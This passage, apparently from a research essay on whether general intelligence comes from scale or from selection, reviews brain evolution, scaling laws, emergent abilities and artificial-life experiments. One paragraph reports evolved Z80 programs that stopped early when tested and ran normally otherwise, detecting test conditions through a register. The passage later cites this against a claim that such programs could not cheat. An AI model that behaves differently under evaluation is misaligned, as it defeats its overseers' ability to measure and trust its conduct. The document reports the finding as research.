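Birds and mammals also show that more than one brain layout works. The mammalian cortex is a layered sheet, while much of the corresponding region in birds consists of dense clusters of cells. The *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) on measuring intelligence in animals describes the two as very different brains with similar circuit concepts. Sensory parts of the bird forebrain have layers and columns of connected cells, much like the cortex.

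Birds and mammals could have inherited the similarity from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno's group in Spain tested this by following the development of sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos. Neurons with matching functions formed at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Other work published that year found that inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, are much alike in birds and mammals. The two lineages therefore seem to have started with some of the same cell types and formed circuits from them in different ways.

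This makes it less likely that general intelligence depends on one improbable design. We still can't estimate how likely human-level intelligence was, because we could only observe a history in which it evolved. The evidence can support either scale or selection. If several layouts work, then the exact architecture matters less than advocates of selection might expect. But selection produced similar circuits twice, which suggests that the range of working circuits may be narrow even if there are many ways to arrange them in a brain. We can't infer from two cases how many other designs would work, and we don't see the ones that failed.

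### The genomic bottleneck

Selection can affect a brain only through what the animal inherits, and an animal's genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

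A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections (synapses) each, or 10^14 in total. To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron in 10^11, which takes about 37 bits. The calculation is:

10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if every letter described wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list them all. The human genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain.

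Zador thinks these rules provide a great deal of innate structure. Spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He argues that AI training therefore has to accomplish what both evolution and childhood learning do for animals, and in 2019 he doubted that larger versions of existing systems would match even a mouse.

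The other reading is that selection could have supplied little more than a compact learning rule for human thought. Children learn reading and algebra, which are too recent for selection to have prepared them for. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, which suggests that one basic circuit can learn many different things. Instructions to copy that circuit more times would take up very little of the genome, so a small genetic change could produce a much larger cortex. He also sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks, and thinks that human intelligence may be a short step from a mouse's. This view is quite close to the scale hypothesis, except that it treats evolving a brain like a mouse's as the hard part.

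The size of the genome is consistent with both readings. The genome is tiny compared with a brain, but its 750 megabytes could still hold a very large number of specific instincts. That is far more space than is needed for the short program that defines a language model's architecture and training method, which is the counterpart of a compact learning rule. The trained parameters of Chinchilla, the language model in the compression tests, take up much more space, nearly 190 times as much as the genome. The estimate that uses the genome as a biological anchor is ambiguous in the same way, because it is based on the number of bytes and not on what they do.

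Zador's group later tested whether a small "genome" could produce an innate skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, the "genome", with 322 times fewer parameters, to generate those connections from labels for each pair of neurons. A network built this way recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing.

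This shows that simple rules can pass on a surprising amount of skill, though a brain would need about 600,000-fold compression. But the experiment gave less support to the idea that the bottleneck also produces better learners. In a similar test with colour photographs, the compressed networks started with a higher score but improved no faster than networks that started from nothing. A network with innate skill at digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. The best result came from transferring only the first two layers of the photograph network to a task with house numbers, where the compressed layers worked better than exact copies. The researchers used gradient descent to find the "genomes", so the experiment doesn't show whether selection would produce them.

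### Cumulative culture

Both readings try to explain the gap between humans and other apes by differences between individual brains. A third explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from earlier ones, as in Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting. If most of the gap comes from this accumulated knowledge, human and ape brains could differ fairly little, as long as the difference made humans much better at learning from each other.

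Larger brains can't explain the start of farming or writing, because people have had brains of roughly the present size for hundreds of thousands of years, while farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. In a 2007 comparison, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of social learning and communication. Part of that advantage may have come from having humans run the tests.

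Chimpanzees can also learn skills from each other that most of them would not work out alone. In an experiment published in 2024, no chimpanzee in a group solved a puzzle box in three months, but several learned how after researchers trained two of their companions. However, chimpanzees seem to lack the long series of improvements, each built on the last.

The other explanations still matter, because something must have made human brains so good at acquiring culture. That could have been extra neurons, selection for attention to other people, or a longer childhood. Culture and brain size could also have reinforced each other, since better tools provided more food, which could support larger brains, which could learn to make better tools. But if culture explains much of the gap, we shouldn't credit all of human achievement to a two-and-a-half-fold increase in cortical neurons.

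### Why the comparisons leave the cause uncertain

Humans differ from chimpanzees in neuron number, language, diet, hands, group life and length of childhood, so comparing the two species can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Adding more species helps only a little, because related species share traits through common ancestry. Fourteen kinds of monkey and ape don't provide fourteen independent tests of whether large brains cause self-control, since many of them inherited both from the same ancestors. Statistical methods can correct for this relatedness, but not for traits that nobody measured.

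Selection also acted on brain size. A lineage in which clever animals left more offspring could develop more neurons, better wiring and a stronger urge to explore. Its larger brain would then be partly a sign of that selection rather than the cause of all the animal's abilities. To separate the effect of brain size from the other effects of selection, researchers would need to compare animals that differ only in brain size, which almost never occur in nature.

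In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that they had bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9%, and the large-brained females did better at a task that required them to tell different numbers of symbols apart. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as the energy argument predicts. This is good evidence that selection for a larger brain can improve learning within a species, but the selection may also have changed how the brains were wired.

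## Controlled experiments on model size and data

Researchers can enlarge a neural network while changing little else, which they can't do with an animal's brain. They train networks of several sizes on the same kind of text, with the same method, and compare the results. In these experiments, the loss falls very predictably as networks and datasets grow, but particular abilities appear much less predictably.

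### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute when the other two were not in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. These results supported the case for scale, because they suggested that the quantity of parameters, data and compute mattered far more than the details of the design.

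However, Kaplan and colleagues wrongly concluded from these results that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers then built models with up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Training programs usually follow a schedule that makes the changes to the parameters smaller as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. This distorted their comparison between size and data, because a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at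 that point.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher than Gopher. "Scale" therefore has to include the amount of training data as well as the size of the network.

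### What ten times the parameters or data buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have trained.

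The first published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a figure, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. Their values implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens for each parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected values imply about 20:

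L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table shows the loss this formula gives for Chinchilla and for larger versions of it, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | Compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1× | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10× | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
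| Ten times the data | 10× | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.9311 |
| Ten times both | 100× | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the size term by 55% but the total loss by only about 2%, since most of the total is E. Size alone is also not enough, because under the formula an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's data would have a loss of 1.8924, slightly higher than that of the model in the last row.

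Four decimal places make the arithmetic easy to follow but overstate the precision. The standard error is about 1,300 for B and 0.03 for E. The error in E is a third of the improvement from using 100 times the compute.

### How far ahead the formula can forecast

Developers now often deliberately exceed the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for much longer is cheaper to run.

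This matters because the formula is least accurate when size and data are out of balance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared it with 404 training runs from an earlier project and 134 of their own. The formula treats the benefits of size and data as independent, so a billion extra tokens should help a small model exactly as much as a large one. In the real runs, increasing both together helped more than this. Videau and colleagues raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which links them:

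L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

The new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% when they predicted three of their own runs that were larger in both size and data than any used for fitting. In the same kind of test on the older set of runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The new formula is probably better, but how much better is still uncertain. The choice matters because, at the compute of the largest models, the two formulas' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ a hundredfold. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also found systematic errors in another of Hoffmann's methods, perhaps the one most popular with other researchers.

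One formula fitted to one set of runs can still give ambiguous forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

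Part of this disagreement arose because the usual method had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. The table shows why this can happen. If 100 times the compute lowers the loss by only 4%, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted compute. It is therefore much safer to forecast that the loss will keep falling than to forecast how much compute is needed to reach a particular loss.

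### Why the loss doesn't show which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over every token, so an important ability may hardly affect it. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 requires doing a certain kind of sum. If a model learns to do these sums and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0, the average falls by 0.0003 nats. Increasing Chinchilla's parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 150 times as much, but the formula doesn't identify which predictions improved.

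Two models can reach almost the same loss but have different abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues taught Basque to two copies of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One copy trained on Basque alone, and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. They ended with almost the same loss on Basque text, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. The copy trained without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which the loss on Basque text didn't reveal.

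Gu and colleagues suggest how smooth progress in the loss can hide sudden changes in knowledge. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model learned almost none of them, even after it had trained on each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share or model size, it suddenly began to learn them. They theorize that training uses a network's limited capacity wherever that lowers the loss most, so a rare subject gets almost no capacity until the network is large enough for that subject to be the best use of what remains.

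The loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, scores stayed near the guessing level until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose quickly. The threshold was about the same for all three sizes. So the loss can help predict an ability once researchers have found its threshold, but it doesn't reveal the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

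### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend in the smaller models. They compared published results for models from five families, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, and listed 137 such abilities. If abilities do appear this way, advocates of scale can hope that the missing parts of general intelligence will also appear as models grow, a claim that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call unfalsifiable.

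In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, the table gives the scores that Berti and colleagues report for three sizes of model on three-digit addition. The calculation in the last column assumes that each answer has four digits and that errors in different digits are independent, so the score for whole answers is the accuracy per digit raised to the fourth power.

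| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The score for whole answers seems to jump between the second and third models, but accuracy per digit rises more steadily. The rise looks steadier still given that the third model is 13 times as large as the second, while the second is only about twice as large as the first. Schaeffer and colleagues found much smoother curves when they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic. When they tested the models on more questions, the small ones did slightly better than chance, where earlier tests had shown no ability.

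Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They are right, and users care about whole answers, but their objection does not undermine Schaeffer's explanation of the jump.

Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes, which is a more serious problem for this explanation. Wei and colleagues found that giving partial credit did not smooth the curves for several tasks, including one on the periodic table and one on writing words in a phonetic alphabet. Du and colleagues also found jumps when they measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer, rather than whether it chose that answer.

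Researchers have proposed other causes as well:

- Wu and Lo divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell before rising, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out at first, so the total seemed flat until both turned upwards.
- Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found almost no emergent abilities unless the prompt contained worked examples. They concluded that the abilities came from in-context learning, though they tested models that are now old.
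- Huang and colleagues found that training a network to memorize a lot of material delays its discovery of general rules, so that it needs a larger size or longer training.

These explanations could all be right for different tasks.

Sun and Wang looked for sudden jumps in the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found only gradual changes with size. But they pooled models with different designs and training data. If those models jumped at different sizes, averaging them would also produce a gradual curve.

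### The role of chance

Most studies of emergence compare one trained model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and often the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 to 250 seeds at each size, and then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers.

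At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, although networks of the same size differed only in their random seed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success when the successful cluster became the larger one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like an emergent ability. It also has a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) of seeing the reverse.

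The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss, so Schaeffer's explanation does not account for them. No networks succeeded below a minimum size; they needed at least three layers, for example. But networks did not usually succeed until they were well above that minimum, so a single run at each size would have made the task look harder than it was.

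Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two existing versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of the models' final layers with random values and trained them further, using 80 random seeds for each mixture of data. When a tenth of the data came from MMLU, the smaller models split into two groups. One scored almost nothing on MMLU, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the larger models scored around or above that level. This confirms that chance matters in language models too, but here it mostly affected whether the models learned to answer in the right format.

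Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of the jumps. They used Pythia, a public family of models whose developers saved copies at many points during training, and studied ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some of the smallest models never learned this. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

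In each run the ability appeared abruptly, at the same time as new attention patterns. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects the current prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to be copied, and the ability depended on both. The useful patterns are sparse, meaning only a few earlier tokens matter.

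Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns caused the ability by taking them from the model saved just after the jump and imposing them on the one saved just before. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the models were small and each task consisted of a single example.

The researchers then trained transformers on an artificial task with a known pattern, in which each output depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the network learned which 3 bits determined another output. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right pattern, the network learned the task almost immediately. Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because it gave the network more chances to find a useful pattern.

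These results give the scale hypothesis a plausible mechanism, in which larger networks find useful internal patterns earlier and more reliably. But MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines tokens without attention, learned the pattern in the artificial task about ten times as well as a transformer. Size may therefore be an inefficient way to make up for a design that finds such patterns slowly. One artificial task can't show whether this is true of language in general.

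### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems, think this debate about jumps misuses the word "emergence". In physics, a property emerges when many parts become organised in a way that allows a simpler description. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. This kind of change can be gradual. Nor is every sudden change emergent, since a computer program may fail until its programmer adds the last line, and nobody would call its success emergent.

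They also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. A quartz crystal's electrical properties come from simple atoms following simple rules, whereas a language model's abilities come from a vast amount of human knowledge, which training uses to adjust every parameter. The text may therefore have in effect programmed the model's skill at a task into it. To show that a capability is emergent, researchers would have to find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it.

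Even this would not satisfy Krakauer and colleagues that a model is intelligent, because they define intelligence as doing more with less. They cite an experiment in which monkeys and people developed a similar pattern of brain activity as they learned associations between symbols by trial and error. People could also develop this pattern within minutes if someone explained the task to them. Krakauer and colleagues say that no one has demonstrated this in a language model. They also say that evolution never selected language models for efficiency, an argument close to the selection strand of the adaptation hypothesis.

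The best available reply comes from a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe. The study examined models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families and found a three-stage mechanism. Early attention heads turn the words in a pattern into abstract symbols, so that "cat dog cat" and "red blue red" both become ABA. Later heads predict the next symbol, and a final set turns it back into a word. A simple program could identify the symbol from the models' internal activity with over 98% accuracy, even for words it had not seen before. The same kind of mechanism worked on three types of reasoning problem. Four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a reliable version of it.

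This is close to the internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. It also shows a model reusing one idea on different problems, which is part of what they mean by intelligence. It suggests that such mechanisms can appear as models grow, though the newer models also had different training data. A model that follows a rule given in its prompt also seems to act somewhat like a person following an explanation.

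The reply does not address their point about efficiency. To develop the mechanism, these models needed far more text than any person could read. Three kinds of puzzle are also a narrow range compared with the uses physicists found for the inverse-square law. Some emergent capabilities in language models can reasonably be called real by a strict standard, but emergent intelligence in Krakauer's sense remains unproven.

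### Text and tasks beyond the training data

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the benefits of size extend to other kinds of text. They trained models on web pages and measured their loss on books and Wikipedia. As the models grew, this loss fell along with the loss on web pages, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. This is good evidence that the benefits are not limited to one source, although people wrote all three kinds of text, often about the same subjects.

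The addition experiments show that performance on familiar data can be misleading. Single-layer networks added numbers perfectly at the lengths used in training, but none could add longer ones, however wide the researchers made them. On examples like those used in training, they performed as well as networks that had learned a general method. More layers made it possible to learn the general method, and further growth made it more likely. This is a modest success for scale, since the test numbers were only five digits longer than those in training.

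Increasing the size of language models seems to increase both memorization and generalization. Berti and colleagues describe a study of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As the models got larger, their answers to trivia questions depended more on how often the relevant phrases had appeared together in the training text, while their answers to translation and mathematics problems depended on this less. A higher average score can therefore come from better recall, better reasoning or both.

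Controlled experiments provide strong evidence that more parameters and data reliably lower the loss on text like the training data. They provide much less evidence about whether larger models become general, or gain abilities that their data don't contain. Researchers need many runs at each model size to measure how the chance of learning a general method changes with size. So far they have done such runs only with small models, such as the Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and the partly retrained Qwen models with up to 1.5 billion.

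## Experiments with evolution inside computers

Researchers can test the role of selection directly by running evolution on a computer. Simulated populations have produced working programs and solved some hard puzzles, but most stop improving early. The stronger results usually come from combining selection with another kind of learning. A small simulation from 1987 shows why the combination can help.

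### How learning helps selection

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated 1,000 organisms, each with a tiny neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 ways to set those connections gave an organism more offspring. Getting 19 of the 20 right was no better than getting none right, so selection could not favour any organism until one had all 20 right by chance.

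One gene controlled each connection. It could set the connection correctly (1), set it wrongly (0) or leave it to learning (?). During its life, an organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its ? connections and stopped if it hit on the right combination. The more tries it had left, the more offspring it could expect:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (tries left ÷ 1,000)

An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed, so its fitness was 1. One with all 20 genes right had a fitness of 20. With 15 right and five left to learning, there were 32 combinations, so the organism needed about 32 tries and had a fitness of about 19.4. With ten left to learning, there were 1,024 combinations, and the chance of success within a lifetime was about 62%. Each extra correct gene made success quicker or more likely, so selection could favour it. Offspring inherited their parents' genes, but not what their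 parents had learned.

At the start, about a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were left to learning, so only about three organisms in 1,000 had no wrong genes. Their descendants took over. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong version of the gene was gone by about the 20th generation. *How to Shift Bias* reports that after 50 generations the average organism had 11 correct genes and left nine connections to learning. Average fitness was about 11.6, compared with about 1 for organisms that couldn't learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

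The run needed only 50,000 organisms, less than a twentieth of the number of possible settings, but this comparison exaggerates the saving because it leaves out the tries each organism made. Nearly every organism in the first generation had a wrong gene and used up all its tries, so that generation alone made about a million tries, roughly as many as there were settings. Hinton and Nowlan point out that a try takes an animal much less effort than producing a new organism. On a computer the two can take about the same amount of computation, and then the main benefit of learning is that selection can build on partial progress.

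Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if the right combination appeared, mating would break it up. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument was wrong. If a perfect organism mates with a random one, the chance of a perfect child is about 1 in 19. But a perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it mates about 20 times and has an expected 20/19 perfect children, just enough for the combination to spread.

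In one simulation, 14 of 100 populations found the right setting without learning in under 150 generations. That is hardly better than random guessing, since 150,000 guesses would have about a 13% chance of including the right setting. Selection did little to find the setting in these runs, though it preserved it once an organism had it. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) adds that search without learning has a fair chance only if the correct genes already have a frequency above about 40%.

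So learning was not strictly necessary, but it made success far more likely, which is a good reason to treat selection and lifetime learning as complements. Hinton and Nowlan also expected learning procedures better than random guessing to strengthen the effect. Gradient descent could be one of these, adjusting a network's connections while selection chooses its design. The effect depends on the learner being able to recognise success. The programmers supplied that ability in the simulation, but in nature it would have had to evolve first.

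### Self-copying programs from random code

Most experiments in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other media, have reproduction built in. Either the software copies the successful programs, or the researchers write an ancestor that can copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying could arise by itself.

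In the main setup, each program was a random string of 64 bytes in a very simple programming language. The software repeatedly picked two programs, joined them, ran the result and split it back into two. The code could overwrite itself while it ran, so one program could end up copying itself over the other. The software did not score the programs, yet self-copying ones took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The choice of language mattered, since no self-copying programs arose in a language with only one instruction, although people can write one in it.

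Later work by some of the same researchers makes this result less impressive as a search. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that finds the first self-copying program before it spreads, then compared the interacting programs with randomly generated code.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copying one |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
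| Random code, every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| Random code, bytes as common as in what the interacting programs wrote | 1.7 million |
| Random code, half of it instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction found self-copying programs about six times faster than uniformly random code did, but the best random mixture found them about 53 times faster than interaction. Knierim and colleagues give 25 times, but they seem to have counted interactions, each of which tests two programs. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers used their knowledge of what a self-copying program needs. For example, they added the byte 64 because it helps a program place its copy exactly 64 positions along. Still, interaction was clearly not a powerful way to find self-copying programs. It was necessary for such a program to spread,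 and natural selection can begin once that happens.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied what selection could produce from 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old processor with no multiplication instruction. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. A program that failed to calculate its polynomial still interacted with another program 30% of the time, while one that succeeded could do so up to 100% of the time. Success therefore gave a program more chances to copy itself, but the program still needed its own copying code.

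The first self-copying programs used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Then a compact design that needed only a few bytes took over, and code for the tasks evolved in the space it left free. The compact design took over even without any tasks, because mutations damaged it less often, but this happened much sooner with tasks. When the researchers penalised slow calculations, some programs evolved to stop early during a test and carry on at other times. They distinguished the two using a processor register that was always zero outside a test.

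Isolated groups solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. Giving a single task to all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as before, was not enough to solve the harder ones, and neither was giving partial credit for near misses. Letting 5% of interactions draw a partner from the whole population worked, which allowed solutions to easy polynomials to spread to groups with harder ones. In this experiment, the variety of problems mattered far more than the size of the population.

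Complexity grew modestly. The most advanced programs, which appeared in runs with 64 groups, calculated sixth-degree polynomials, and the 32-byte limit left little room for anything more complex. The population solved more of the harder tasks when the software copied programs automatically, so an engineer who wants capable programs has little reason to make reproduction evolve as well.

### Systems that invent their own problems

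Even with unlimited memory, a population can run out of useful problems to solve. *TerraLingua* (2026) attributes the stagnation of classic artificial-life systems to worlds that are too simple to reward further change. On Earth, organisms keep creating new problems for each other. For example, when trees grow taller, longer necks become more useful to giraffes. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and increasingly complex things.

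Open-endedness is central to Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms, which would create their own training environments. He and his colleagues tried this part of the plan with *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), a system that creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers.

POET keeps a population of courses, each with its own walker, and repeats three steps:

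1. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers do well. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers and differs enough from earlier courses.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a walker if another one does better there.

The first version stopped producing new solvable courses after about 20,000 rounds, because its courses could contain only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) used small evolved networks to draw the ground, which allowed almost any shape. It also changed the test for novelty, counting a course as new if the walkers ranked in a different order on it than on earlier courses. This version was still producing new courses after 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly than at first. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor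 cores.

To test whether the walkers needed this history, the researchers took 15 courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them directly, with as much computation as POET had used on each. Two standard training methods solved many of the early courses but none of the late ones. Starting with flat ground and gradually raising it to its final shape also fell short of POET's results. This is good evidence that the hard courses required detours through other problems, which a human designer would have been unlikely to choose.

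But POET produced a collection of skills rather than one general agent, because its walkers tended to specialise in particular kinds of course. Wang and colleagues also accept that a world of obstacle courses will eventually run out of new challenges.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 position paper that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended if what it produces keeps surprising an observer but becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of it. Television static fails the second condition because there is nothing to learn from it. They argue that a model trained on a fixed set of data fails the first because an observer could eventually learn everything it can produce.

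This argument is fairly convincing as a claim about endless discovery, but it is less relevant to AGI, which only has to match people. It also doesn't require evolution. Hughes and colleagues discuss evolutionary algorithms as one route to open-endedness, alongside RL and self-improving language models. A supporter of scale could accept their conclusion and use a large pretrained model to generate the new problems.

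*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes replacing gradient descent entirely with selection among programs that compete for computing power. So far the proposal is theoretical. Zare argues that such programs couldn't cheat to get a reward because there wouldn't be one. The Z80 programs that stopped early during tests are a reason to doubt this, since selection favoured them for behaving differently in tests than at other times.

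### Evolution strategies and gradient descent

Evolutionary methods can also train the same networks that gradient descent trains, which makes a direct comparison possible. The usual method, evolution strategies, makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters and scores them all. It then updates the original:

new parameter = old parameter + step size × average of (score × change)

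If adding 0.1 to a parameter gives a score of 5 and subtracting 0.1 gives a score of 3, the average of score × change is (5 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.1, so the parameter goes up. With enough copies, this average points in roughly the direction that calculus would give, so evolution strategies partly estimate a gradient by trial and error. They also keep only one parent network at a time, unlike a natural population, which preserves many variants.

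In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning. The computers had to share little more than their scores, so training sped up almost in proportion to the number of computers. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18. On Atari video games, an hour of training on 720 cores gave results roughly comparable to a day of training with a gradient method, better on 23 games and worse on 28. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much experience of the games, but less computation for each step.

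This advantage doesn't carry over easily to pretraining. In a game, an RL system has to try actions to learn which ones work, so its gradients are noisy too. When a model predicts text, calculus gives the direction of improvement for every parameter, using about three times as much computation as the prediction itself. Testing thirty noisy copies of the model takes as much computation as thirty predictions and gives only one score per copy.

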